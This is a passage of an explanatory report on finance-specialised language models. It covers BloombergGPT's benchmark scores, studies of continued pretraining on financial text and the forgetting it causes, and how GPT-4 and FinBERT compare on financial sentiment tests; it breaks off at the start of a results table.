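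The FiQA result is much stronger. BloombergGPT led the next best model by 22 points, a gap far too large to be chance even with only 235 test texts. The mix of labels may explain why it did so much better here than on PhraseBank. Only 18 of the 235 texts are neutral, so the task is mostly to tell good news from bad. PhraseBank mainly tests whether a model separates neutral from positive where the annotators did, and a model can learn little about that from five examples.

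BloombergGPT answered 43% of ConvFinQA questions correctly, seven points more than BLOOM and over 13 points more than the two smaller models. The task was slightly easier than an ordinary conversation because the prompt included the correct answers to earlier questions, so mistakes could not build up. All the models had to answer without writing out any working. Li and colleagues later found that GPT-4, a general model, scored well above BloombergGPT on the same public sentiment and calculation tests.

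### Bloomberg's own sentiment tests

The most striking margins in the BloombergGPT paper come from five sentiment datasets that Bloomberg made for its own use. Three are labelled by how a text is likely to affect investors' long-term confidence in a company. The other two cover news about companies' environmental and social policies and news about countries' economies. Two annotators labelled each text, and a third settled disagreements. Bloomberg left out ambiguous texts, which probably makes these tests easier than the work Bloomberg needs the model to do.

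Wu and colleagues give the share of neutral texts in each collection, so it is possible to work out what always answering "neutral" would score:

| Collection | Neutral share | Always "neutral" | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity News | 87% | 81.0 | 79.6 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Equity social media | 83% | 75.3 | 72.4 | 66.5 | 71.4 | 68.0 |
| Company press conferences | 75% | 64.3 | 65.1 | 25.1 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
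| Environmental and social news | 53% | 36.7 | 46.1 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| Country news | 60% | 45.0 | 49.1 | 13.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| Average | | 60.4 | 62.5 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 33.4 |

On Equity News, BloombergGPT scored nearly 59 points higher than the next best model but slightly lower than a program that doesn't use the story as input. Averaged over the five collections, it scored two points higher than that program. The general models scored lower than the program on every collection.

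BloombergGPT may have learned something about sentiment even where its score is near the guess. A model that caught about two thirds of the positive and negative stories in Equity News and wrongly flagged 22% of the neutral ones would have a weighted F1 of about 80, roughly the same as the program's, but it would be far more useful to an investor looking for news that matters. Scores for each label would show whether BloombergGPT behaves like this, but Wu and colleagues report only the weighted F1. The better evidence of skill is on environmental and social news, where BloombergGPT scores more than nine points above the guess, and on country news, where it scores four points above.

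The general models' scores on Equity News are low enough to need a separate explanation. Since 87% of the stories are neutral, GPT-NeoX's score of 14.2 means it labelled at most about a tenth of the neutral ones correctly. This is odd given the prompts. Wu and colleagues drew five solved examples at random for each test story. If the examples had the same mix of labels as the test set, about half of the prompts (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50) showed only neutral examples.

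A lack of financial knowledge is an unlikely cause, because a model needs none to copy the label it has just seen five times. The prompt may be part of the problem. It asked only "what is the sentiment" towards a company and did not explain that "neutral" meant unlikely to change investors' long-term confidence, so a model could reasonably label a cheerful story about a minor product positive. Length may also matter, because the general models came close to the guess only on social media posts, which run to 15 or 20 tokens, while the Equity News stories run to 150 or 200. BloombergGPT answered "neutral" far more often, with the same prompt and the same stories. The published results do not show whether it had learned Bloomberg's labelling convention from the examples or simply tended to give that answer.

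Wu and colleagues write that BloombergGPT leads by at least 25 points on every collection except social media, but in their table it leads OPT-66B by only 14.7 points on environmental and social news.

### Other possible causes of the lead

BloombergGPT differed from the three general models in more than its financial text. It trained on 569 billion tokens, against 472 billion for GPT-NeoX, 366 billion for BLOOM and 300 billion for OPT. Only about a third of the text used to train BLOOM, the largest of the three, was English, so BloombergGPT trained on more than four times as much English text as BLOOM. GPT-NeoX used about a third as much computing power as BloombergGPT, and OPT about two thirds.

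If general quality accounts for some of the lead, BloombergGPT should also do better on tests that have nothing to do with finance. Wu and colleagues ran many of these, partly to check that the financial text had not harmed the model's general abilities:

| Group of tests | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT-66B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public financial tests | 62.5 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
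| Reading comprehension | 61.2 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 49.4 |
| Linguistic tests | 60.6 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 58.3 |
| Recall of knowledge | 66.5 | 63.1 | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-bench Hard) | 42.0 | 40.3 | 39.6 | 44.9 |

BloombergGPT led the next best model by 8 points on finance and 11 on reading comprehension. On MultiRC, a reading test that uses short paragraphs on general subjects, it scored 62, while the three general models scored between 19 and 27. That result makes the general models' failures on Equity News look less like a gap in financial knowledge. Reading comprehension is also the general ability closest to ConvFinQA, in which a model answers questions about a supplied page, so some of BloombergGPT's seven-point lead there probably has the same cause as its lead in reading comprehension.

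General quality does not fully explain BloombergGPT's 22-point lead over BLOOM on FiQA. BloombergGPT was only about two points ahead on the linguistic tests, and BLOOM did better on knowledge and difficult reasoning. The FiQA lead therefore remains the best evidence in the paper that financial text improved a skill.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, would have been a stronger baseline. Its published averages were 67.0 on reading comprehension and 63.4 on the linguistic tests, both higher than BloombergGPT's. Wu and colleagues could not run GPT-3 on the financial tests because they had no access to it. Meta's LLaMA, which was closer to BloombergGPT in size, came out while they were writing, and they had not received its weights.

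"BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance" credits the model's success, in decreasing order of importance, to the carefully prepared internal data, the tokenizer, and the up-to-date architecture. It reports no experiment that changed one of these and kept the others fixed. The tokenizer and architecture are not specific to finance, although giving each digit its own token may well help with a company's accounts.

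Wu and colleagues also made choices in the scoring that affect the results. For questions with a fixed list of answers, they tried three ways of choosing among them:

- **Regular:** choose the answer to which the model gives the highest probability.
- **Calibration:** divide that probability by the one the model gives to the same answer after seeing only the word "Answer:".
- **Normalisation:** divide it by the number of tokens in the answer.

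The choice of method can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 after reading a story and "neutral" 0.3. The regular method picks "positive". If the model gives the two words 0.4 and 0.1 without the story, calibration scores "positive" at 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 and "neutral" at 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, and picks "neutral". For each model and task, Wu and colleagues report whichever method scored best. Taking the best of three noisy scores raises the reported results a little, and a user with no labelled data would not know which method to pick. The practice applied equally to all four models, so it does not clearly favour BloombergGPT. Wu and colleagues also chose the number of solved examples in the prompts after the fact, using the number that gave the best average across the models.

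Another difference is that BloombergGPT had probably trained on the test texts. Wu and colleagues say that FinPile is likely to contain unlabelled copies of the texts in both the internal and the public tests. They add that some of this text is on the open web, so the other models may have trained on it too. Unlabelled copies do not reveal the answers, but they make the wording familiar, and the other models are least likely to have trained on Bloomberg's premium and internal content. Testing on texts from after July 2022, where FinPile ends, would have avoided the problem. Wu and colleagues did this for the held-out loss but not for the sentiment tests.

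Outside researchers cannot rerun any of this. Bloomberg has not released the model, because people can extract long passages of training text from a model's weights, and much of FinPile is text that the company sells.

### Facts and query code

Some of the benefits in the paper are easier to connect to the financial text than the sentiment scores are. When Wu and colleagues asked for the chief executives of companies, BloombergGPT got all five of the published examples right, including Philippe Donnet at the Italian insurer Generali. GPT-NeoX got all five wrong, once naming a Citigroup chief executive who had left in 2021. The team chose these examples, but says it found no case where another model knew the answer and BloombergGPT did not. BloombergGPT also had the highest average score at turning company names into stock tickers, although BLOOM beat it on most of the tests that only involved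 finding names. Both tasks depend on facts about companies, which a user can also look up and put in the prompt.

The team also used BloombergGPT to write Bloomberg Query Language (BQL), the code customers use to request data. Given three examples in the prompt, it turned "Get me the last price and market cap for Apple" into a valid query with the right field names and ticker.

### What Bloomberg uses now

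Bloomberg now answers such questions with other models. Its current system is ASKB, a chat interface on the Bloomberg Terminal, the company's subscription service for market data and news. Wayne Barlow, who heads Terminal products, said in April 2026 that BloombergGPT was a research model and is "not used at all in any of our products", according to A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*. Bloomberg's products combine commercial models, open-weight models and its own smaller ones. Barlow said different parts of the system use different models, sometimes for speed and sometimes because one model is best at a particular task.

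Bloomberg still uses its financial text, but it now retrieves documents when a customer asks a question, so the model does not need to have trained on them. According to The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*, several AI agents work in parallel to retrieve and analyse material from Bloomberg's data, documents, news and research, and the answers name their sources. According to Markets Media, ASKB also shows the BQL code behind any data analysis, so users can check or extend it.

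This is only indirect evidence about the value of financial pretraining. BloombergGPT dated from 2023 and had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, a step Wu and colleagues listed as future work, so any company would probably have replaced it by 2026. Barlow did not say what text the smaller in-house models train on. Still, Bloomberg had the data, the engineers and a working method for training a large financial model, and it chose to build its main AI product largely on models that others had trained.

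ASKB became generally available in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's Dutch-language press release *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026). Barlow told A-Team Insight that the company checks each new model against internal accuracy targets and can automatically check whether a number in a summary came from the cited source. As of April, Bloomberg had published neither the targets nor the results.

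## If the same model reads more filings and news, how much does it gain?

When developers continue pretraining a general model on raw financial text, its average score on finance tests typically changes by between minus one and plus five points. Gains of ten points or more come from studies that put questions and answers into the training text, and much of that improvement probably comes from practice at answering questions.

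All of these studies compare a base model with a further-trained copy of itself, which Bloomberg never did for BloombergGPT.

### FinPythia

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023), Xie, Aggarwal and Ahmad at Amazon trained two versions of Pythia, an open general model, on 23.9 billion more tokens, about 8% of the amount in Pythia's original training. The versions had 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. News articles from 2016 to 2022 supplied 83.5% of the words, and 10-K filings from 1993 to 2022 supplied the rest. Training the larger model took 18 days on a single rented server. The researchers then tested each model with five solved examples in the prompt.

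| Test (F1) | Pythia 1B | FinPythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B | FinPythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBank | 43.9 | 46.5 | 55.8 | 64.4 |
| FiQA | 56.3 | 44.5 | 61.3 | 53.0 |
| Headline | 44.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Names in loan agreements | 49.2 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 48.4 |
| Reported average | 48.5 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 |

The paper reports gains of 2.8% for the small model and 8.3% for the large one. These are relative gains (54.8 ÷ 50.6 ≈ 1.083), equal to 1.4 and 4.2 points. (The paper prints the small model's first PhraseBank score as 4.394, but the average is only correct if the score is 43.9.) Both models improved on three of the four tests but got worse on FiQA, by 12 points for the small model and 8 for the large one.

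The choice of solved examples can change these scores as much as the financial text did. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues drew the examples from a fixed pool of 50 per test, and the original 1B model averaged 53.1 instead of 48.5. That 4.6-point difference is larger than either gain from the financial text.

They also reran two of Bloomberg's baselines on their own version of the tests. GPT-NeoX's FiQA score rose from 50.6 to 73.9, while OPT-66B's fell from 51.6 to 37.4. Scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, even for the same model on the same test. BloombergGPT's 75.1 on FiQA was the best sign that its financial text had improved a skill, but much of that 22-point lead may have come from the prompts and the choice of test texts.

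The models' answers show some of what the extra text added. When Xie and colleagues asked what a SPAC is (a shell company that raises money from investors to buy another business), the original 6.9B Pythia model wrote that it was an acronym for "Space". FinPythia described it more or less correctly. Pythia introduced the fund manager Cathie Wood as the founder of an organic marketing company, while FinPythia named her firm, Ark Investment Management. But FinPythia gave a muddled comparison of bonds with stocks, saying that buying a stock means buying shares in "the company that the bond represents". In these few examples, FinPythia had picked up names and terms more reliably than an understanding of finance.

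### A well-chosen tenth of the text

Xie and colleagues also tried training the 1B model on only a tenth of the corpus, 2.39 billion tokens. They ranked the documents in three ways and took the top tenth each time:

- **Similarity:** how closely a document resembles sentences from the four tests' training sets, with the labels removed. A language toolkit turns each text into a list of numbers, and the ranking compares the lists.
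- **Novelty:** how badly a very small Pythia model predicts the document. A high loss suggests text unlike what Pythia has already trained on.
- **Diversity:** how evenly a document's words spread across nouns, verbs, numbers and other types. A page of almost nothing but figures scores low.

The last column gives each model's average over ten test runs with different random draws, and the standard deviation in brackets.

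| Added text | PhraseBank | FiQA | Headline | Names | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 65.3 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 53.1 (7.5) |
| All 23.9 billion tokens | 59.2 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.1 (2.5) |
| A tenth, with no ranking | 64.8 | 59.9 | 41.4 | 51.3 | 54.3 (8.9) |
| Most similar tenth | 67.1 | 50.8 | 71.6 | 49.5 | 59.8 (9.7) |
| Most diverse tenth | 69.6 | 58.1 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 58.4 (8.3) |
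| Most novel tenth | 73.7 | 45.9 | 39.1 | 48.7 | 51.8 (13.1) |
| Tenth chosen by all three | 62.6 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 48.3 | 59.4 (9.3) |
| Only the tests' training sentences, without labels | 66.8 | 72.3 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 57.1 (13.2) |

Training on the most similar tenth of the corpus beat training on all of it by 4.6 points. With ten runs each, the standard error of that gap is √((9.7² + 2.5²) ÷ 10), or about 3.2 points, so the result is only suggestive. Training on the full corpus improved on the original model by 2.0 points, which is less than the standard error of 2.5 points.

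The averages also hide large differences between tests. Training on the most similar tenth added 14 points on PhraseBank but lost 14 on FiQA, and almost all of its net gain came from a 26-point rise on Headline. Ranking by similarity also requires text from the tests the model is meant to do well on. Ranking by diversity did nearly as well without that text.

Selecting documents by novelty alone left the model slightly worse than no extra training. One possible reason is that text can be hard to predict because it is new or because it is garbage, such as a broken table or spam. Xie and colleagues also tried giving every document some chance of selection, weighted by its rank, but this scored lower than taking the top tenth under all four rankings.

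In the last row, training on 0.24 million tokens from the four tests' training sets, with the labels removed, did at least as well as training on 23.9 billion tokens of news and filings, though with a very wide spread. This is similar to Araci's result with PhraseBank's own training sentences. Volume seems to matter much less than the choice of text, as Choe and colleagues also found for encoder models.

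The copies trained on the most novel tenth and the most diverse tenth had almost the same held-out loss on financial text, but their average F1 scores differed by 6.6 points. Xie and colleagues concluded that held-out loss is a poor guide to task performance.

### Filings alone level off early

Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, measured only held-out loss. Ponnock trained the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, a small general model from Meta, on 400 million tokens of 10-Ks, 10-Qs and the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote. The filings cover 1,000 companies over ten years. Ponnock kept the long prose sections, such as risk factors and the notes to the accounts, and dropped whatever did not convert cleanly into prose, which would include most tables. Training each model took less than ten hours on one GPU.

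The loss on filings fell fastest over the first 200 million tokens and began to flatten after about 250 million, about 1% of the size of the FinPythia corpus. Ponnock fits the curve with a power law, loss = *a* × *N*^(−*b*), where *N* is the number of tokens and *b* is much smaller than 1. If *b* were 0.02, for example, doubling the text would lower the loss by only 1.4%. Ponnock suggests that a model picks up the patterns in filings quickly because filings follow such regular conventions. The loss on a sample of Wikipedia text changed by about 0.01 at most, so there was no sign of forgetting on that measure.

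Ponnock ran no task tests and lists them as future work. The flattening therefore shows only that a model soon stops getting better at predicting the prose of filings. The model may have learned the stock sentences and little else. Questions about a filing often depend on its tables, which this corpus mostly leaves out. Ponnock also does not say whether the test filings came from companies or years missing from the training set. This could matter because companies reuse much of their wording from one year to the next.

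### Why raw text can make a model worse at answering

Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, found that training on raw financial text could lower a model's scores. They trained Meta's LLaMA-7B further on a year of news about more than 7,000 stocks and ran the five public tests Bloomberg had used, with similar prompts. The average score fell from 58.6 to 57.6. But when they fine-tuned both the original and the news-trained model on labelled examples, the news-trained model scored higher, 80.9 to 79.9.

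Their explanation is that the model had gained knowledge but lost some of its ability to respond to a prompt. A base model is trained only to continue text. It can answer questions because its general training included many kinds of text in which an answer follows a question. News articles contain far less of this variety, so training on many of them weakens that ability. Fine-tuning restores it, and the model can then use what it learned from the news in its answers.

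The paper's finance results are weaker evidence of harm than its word "drastic" suggests. Scores on four of the five finance tests changed by less than a point, and nearly all of the drop came from FiQA, where the score fell from 69.2 to 64.9 on 235 texts. The drop was larger on the paper's medical tests, and the score rose on its legal tests. The FiQA loss may still be real, because scores on that test also fell for both sizes of FinPythia.

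The remedy, which Cheng and colleagues call AdaptLLM, turns each article into a reading comprehension text with about two exercises. A program searches the article for simple patterns and writes questions from them. The headline becomes the answer to a request for a summary. Two sentences joined by "Therefore" become a question about whether the first implies the second, with the answer yes, and two joined by "However" become an example of contradiction. Cheng and colleagues then mixed in general instructions, which are everyday questions and tasks, unrelated to finance, with good answers. The best mix for finance had two parts general instructions to one part articles.

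| Further training of LLaMA-7B | Average on five finance tests |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6 |
| Raw news | 57.6 |
| News with exercises | 60.0 |
| General instructions only | 62.2 |
| Raw news and general instructions | 61.7 |
| News with exercises and general instructions | 63.4 |

General instructions, with no financial text, accounted for 3.6 of AdaptLLM's 4.8-point gain. Adding the news with its exercises raised the score another 1.2 points, while adding the raw news lowered it by half a point. The largest improvement was on ConvFinQA, where the score rose from 29.2 to 41.5.

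LLaMA-7B, the general model in the first row, scored 58.6 with 7 billion parameters. The three larger general models in Bloomberg's comparison scored 54.4 at best. BloombergGPT's 62.5 is therefore about eight points above the best of Bloomberg's 2023 baselines, but only about four above LLaMA-7B.

*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (Ueda, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger gain. On 18 tasks, including sentiment, names, headlines in several languages and calculations, Llama-3-8B averaged 24.9 and a finance version of it averaged 35.9. Ueda and colleagues downloaded the finance version from a later project by Cheng and others, who add questions and answers to the training documents, a method called instruction pretraining.

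We cannot tell from this comparison how much of the eleven-point gain comes from the financial text and how much from practice at answering questions. Llama-3-8B is a base model with no training in following instructions, and several of the tasks require a worked solution that ends in a set phrase. A model that has practised answering questions will do better at these tasks whatever the subject. Five of the tests also follow the set-up used by the finance model's own developers. A version of Llama-3-8B trained on general documents with questions and answers would separate the two effects. In the AdaptLLM experiment, the nearest equivalent achieved three quarters of the gain.

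The same difficulty affects the largest model in this group. *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (Qianfan team, Baidu AI Cloud, 2025) describes training a 70-billion-parameter base model on tens of billions of tokens of Chinese financial text in two stages. The text included questions that other models had written from key facts in the corpus, and the second stage gave these questions more weight.

| Chinese test | Base model | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
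|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceIQ (7,173 professional exam questions) | 74.5 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| FLAME-Cer (700 certification questions) | 73.7 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| OpenFinData | 73.3 | 86.9 | 88.5 |

A gain of five to six points on FinanceIQ is well beyond chance, since the test is large enough for a standard error of about half a point. The gain suggests that model size alone does not remove the benefit, at least for exam knowledge in Chinese. But the tests are mostly multiple-choice and the training text contained questions, so some of the gain may again come from practice.

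### Comparisons that equalise the practice

Giving both copies the same instruction training and varying only the financial text avoids this problem. Japanese researchers have done the most work of this kind, in several steps.

Hirano and Imajo (2024), in *Construction of Domain-specified Japanese Large Language Model for Finance through Continual Pre-training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Japanese model on 370 million more tokens of central bank speeches, company reports and similar documents, some of which they had reformatted as questions. Its average score on a Japanese finance benchmark rose from 0.434 to 0.472. They note that the difference is not statistically significant, but stress that the score rose on all five tests.

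The published error margins imply that the tuned model got two more questions right on the 38-question securities analysis test and six more on the 57-question broker exam. Those eight questions account for over 80% of the improvement in the average. On the accountancy exam, which has about 400 questions, the tuned model got one more right.

In a follow-up, *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data* (Hirano and Imajo, 2024), they added general instruction training to this finance model without any more training. They took the difference in weights between the general model's instruction-tuned and base versions and added it to the finance model's weights:

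finance chat model = finance model + (general chat model − general base model)

The merged model scored 0.494 on the same benchmark, and the general chat model scored 0.491. The gain from financial text was therefore 0.003, down from 0.038 before instruction training, although adding weights in this way may have lost some of what the finance model had learned. On a test of written answers, the merged model scored 2.58 out of 10 and the general chat model scored 0.03. But the general chat model gave no output to at least one question and scored lower than its own untuned base model, so its 0.03 is weak evidence of how much it knows about finance.

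Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026) ran the cleanest test of this in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*. They fine-tuned two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each on 9.5 billion tokens of questions with worked reasoning. They then did the same to copies that had first gone through continued pretraining on Japanese financial web text.

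| Test | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | With financial text first | gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | With financial text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five finance tests | 70.7 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
| Of which, financial planner exam | 55.0 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 62.7 |
| Written dialogue (out of 10) | 8.42 | 8.46 | 8.43 | 8.21 |

The financial text added 1.1 points to one model and 2.9 to the other. The exam for Japanese financial planners accounts for nearly all of the first gain and about two thirds of the second, while sentiment scores barely changed. That exam presumably depends on local rules that are rare in general models' training data, so extra reading should help most there. The dialogue score of gpt-oss-20b fell, entirely because of its first replies in each conversation.

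### Training on documents and answers together

Later developers run continued pretraining and instruction training together from the start. Salesforce's FinDAP project does this, then trains the model to prefer better answers. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025) describe the project in *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* and report that each stage contributes different abilities.

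The company Dragon LLM used this approach to train five models. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, explain that a model learns the concepts of the field from raw documents, while training on instruction data preserves its ability to follow requests. They started with models that were already good at conversation, trained them on about two million samples, 54% of them financial, and compared each with its original version.

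| English test | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining financial acronyms | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.52 |
| MMLU Finance (exam questions) | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| FiQA | 0.68 → 0.86 | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.69 → 0.83 |
| PhraseBank | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.68 |
| All 13 tests: better, worse, tied | 7, 6, 0 | 11, 2, 0 | 5, 4, 4 |

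Caillaut and colleagues conclude that their models consistently beat the baselines on financial benchmarks, but only Qwen3 does. For Llama and Gemma, the wins and losses nearly balance. Qwen3 gained 41 points on FiQA but only four on PhraseBank, so better financial understanding can't plausibly explain all of the FiQA gain. The model may have learned which labels the test expects.

Acronyms are the exception, with all five models improving in both French and English. The finance version of the 8B Llama scored 0.48, about the same as the 70B model without the extra training, which scored 0.47. Knowing what an abbreviation stands for depends on having seen it, so extra text can make up for a model's smaller size on this task.

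### What the model forgets

Continued pretraining changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Each step adjusts them to predict financial text better, even if that makes the model worse at something else.

Xie and colleagues wrote that FinPythia kept its general abilities, but their table shows a loss on HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short description. The 1B model's score fell from 47.8% to 42.5% after training on the full corpus and to about 45% after training on a tenth of it. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the model scored 26% before and after. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had almost no ability on this test to lose.

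Stronger models have more existing ability to lose in further training. After Dragon LLM's training, Qwen3 32B's score on a coding test fell from 0.88 to 0.50 and Gemma's from 0.86 to 0.78, while Llama 70B's rose slightly. Only 2.2% of the training samples involved code, mathematics or reasoning. Part of Qwen3's drop may reflect a lost habit of responding to the chat format rather than lost coding skill, because the original model scored only 0.37 when Caillaut and colleagues tested it without that format. Training also changed an automatic toxicity score for the models' responses to hostile prompts. The score nearly tripled for Llama 70B and almost quadrupled for the 8B Qwen model, both from low starting points, and fell by half or more for two other models.

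Later training can also erase financial knowledge. *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* (2026) reports a model's score on a Japanese finance benchmark after each of three stages of training. The score rose from 45.0 to 53.5 in the first stage, fell to 31.6 in the second, which taught numerical reasoning, and recovered only to 49.6 in the third. Without the second stage, the final score was 56.2, but the model was worse at arithmetic.

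Developers have three main defences against forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024) covers 41 specialised models, 22 of which used some technique from the research on forgetting.

The simplest way to limit forgetting is to use a small learning rate. Xie and colleagues used the lowest rate from Pythia's original training, and Hirano and Imajo used an even lower one. But a small rate also makes the model learn less from the new text, which may be one reason the Japanese gains were so small.

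Recent work more often mixes in general text, to help the model retain its old abilities while it learns new ones. The Qianfan team combined financial and general text in its first stage for this reason. About 16% of Dragon LLM's samples were general and another 20% were translations. On general tests other than coding, its models mostly stayed within a few points of their starting scores. The coding result suggests that mixing in other text mainly protects the abilities that text covers.

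The third defence needs no further training. A developer averages the weights of the finance model with those of its base model:

merged weight = base weight + λ × (finance weight − base weight)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.60 in the finance model, a λ of 0.7 gives 0.57. Ueda and colleagues tried nine values of λ for Llama-3-8B, and the best, 0.7, scored 36.5 against 35.9 for the finance version alone. They describe this as recovering lost general knowledge, but the 0.6-point gain is weak support because their tests were all financial and they picked λ on the same 18 tasks they report. Two merging methods that were more elaborate scored below the finance version. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) reports that merging also helps after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, by recovering financial abilities the starting model already had.

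## Is a specialised model still better at judging sentiment?

A small encoder model still beats general models when fine-tuned on thousands of labelled sentences like the ones it will judge. On other financial text, a current general model usually does as well or better with no labelled examples. Most of the specialised model's advantage comes from the labels, and training on financial text adds a few points.

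### GPT-4 against the specialists in 2023

In July 2023, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan tested two general models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, on eight public datasets, with and without solved examples in the prompt. They compared the results with BloombergGPT's published scores and with encoder models fine-tuned for each task. GPT-4 scored lower than the fine-tuned models at finding names and higher at calculation. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for sentiment and headlines.

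| Model | PhraseBank | FiQA | Tweets about stocks | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five examples | 79 | 78.3 | 70.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 83 | 87.2 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 86 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| BloombergGPT, five examples | 51 | 75.1 | not tested | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuned encoder model | 84 (FinBERT) | 87.1 (RoBERTa) | 72.0 (RoBERTa for Twitter) | 95.4 (BERT) |

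The copied scores come from different test splits, so some of the gaps are less exact than they look. FinBERT's 84 is Araci's macro F1 on all of PhraseBank, while GPT-4's 86 is a weighted F1 on a fifth of it. Both models are 86% accurate, so they tie on that measure. On FiQA, Li and colleagues tested on 223 texts they drew themselves, while Bloomberg used a different 235. GPT-4's 13-point lead over BloombergGPT is smaller than the 23 points that GPT-NeoX gained when Xie and colleagues reran it with their own prompts and test texts. On Headline, the two groups asked different numbers of questions.

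The 35-point gap on PhraseBank is too wide for a change of test split to explain. Part of it probably comes from instruction training. GPT-4 could follow a written description of the task and scored 83 with no examples, whereas BloombergGPT's prompt contained five solved examples and no description.

Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 specialises in finance, so the gap between their scores on the same tests shows how much general progress helps. GPT-4 scored seven points higher on PhraseBank, ten on FiQA, two on tweets and eleven on Headline.

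Headline gives the clearest evidence that labelled examples help. An ordinary BERT, with no extra training on financial text beyond fine-tuning on labelled headlines, beat GPT-4 by more than nine points. On FiQA, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, also a general model, finished one point behind GPT-4, a difference of about two of the 223 texts.

No two rows of the table differ only in the financial text used for training. The closest measure of its effect on FinBERT is Araci's own control, in which training on Reuters news raised accuracy by one point. BloombergGPT's scores show that using financial text for half the training data did not compensate for a 2022-style base model's weaker general ability compared with GPT-4.

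### How far the annotators agreed

GPT-4 and FinBERT may both have scored no higher than 86% because inconsistent labels in PhraseBank limit the score a model can reach. Five to eight people judged each sentence, and the majority's choice counts as the right answer. Annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative and 94.2% when separating negative from neutral, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral.

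Araci reports how many sentences fall at each level of annotator agreement, which lets us estimate how often a single annotator would match the majority. The estimate below uses the midpoint of each band.

| Annotators who chose the majority label | Sentences | Expected matches for one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,262 | 2,262 |
| 75% to 99% | 1,191 | 1,036 |
| 66% to 74% | 765 | 536 |
| 50% to 65% | 627 | 361 |
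| All | 4,845 | 4,195 (87%) |

An annotator agrees with the majority 82% of the time on average if we take the bottom of every band, and 91% if we take the top. A model with 86% accuracy therefore matches the majority about as often as one of the annotators would. A model can score higher because a majority's choices are more regular than one person's, but to do so it must learn which mildly positive sentences these annotators called neutral. That knowledge is of little use elsewhere, so differences of two or three points near the top of PhraseBank mean very little.

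In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), of the asset manager BlackRock, report macro F1 separately for each level of agreement. They tested three OpenAI models without solved examples, along with two versions of FinBERT. Araci's version had trained on 3,101 of the test sentences. FinBERT-tone, the Hong Kong group's model fine-tuned on 10,000 sentences from analyst reports, had not trained on PhraseBank.

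| Model | 50–65% agreed | 66–74% | 75–99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araci's FinBERT | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| FinBERT-tone | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o, label only | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini, label only | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Araci's FinBERT scores highest in every comparison, but it had seen most of the test sentences, with their labels, during training. The fair comparison is between FinBERT-tone and GPT-4o. They tie on sentences where people agree about the sentiment, and GPT-4o leads by 11 to 12 points on the sentences people dispute most. Over the whole collection, GPT-4o's lead is small, 0.78 to 0.75.

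GPT-4o made the same kind of error as the human annotators. It mixed up positive and negative in only about 0.2% of sentences, but it labelled a fifth of the neutral sentences positive. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, labelled 43% of the neutral sentences positive. Asking for written reasoning also made the other models less accurate. When GPT-4.1 had to reason at length first, its score on the sentences where all annotators agreed fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

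Some of those extra errors are defensible. Annotators generally marked even a 1% rise in sales as positive, while models that reasoned at length sometimes judged the rise too small to matter. Vamvourellis and Mehta call that judgment economically sound, but it still counts as an error on PhraseBank because the labels record annotators' quick impressions of the wording.

### Current models on the same data

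Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested twelve methods and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences whose labels all annotators agreed on. A program that always answered "neutral" would score about 61% on these sentences.

| Method | Accuracy | Trained on PhraseBank? |
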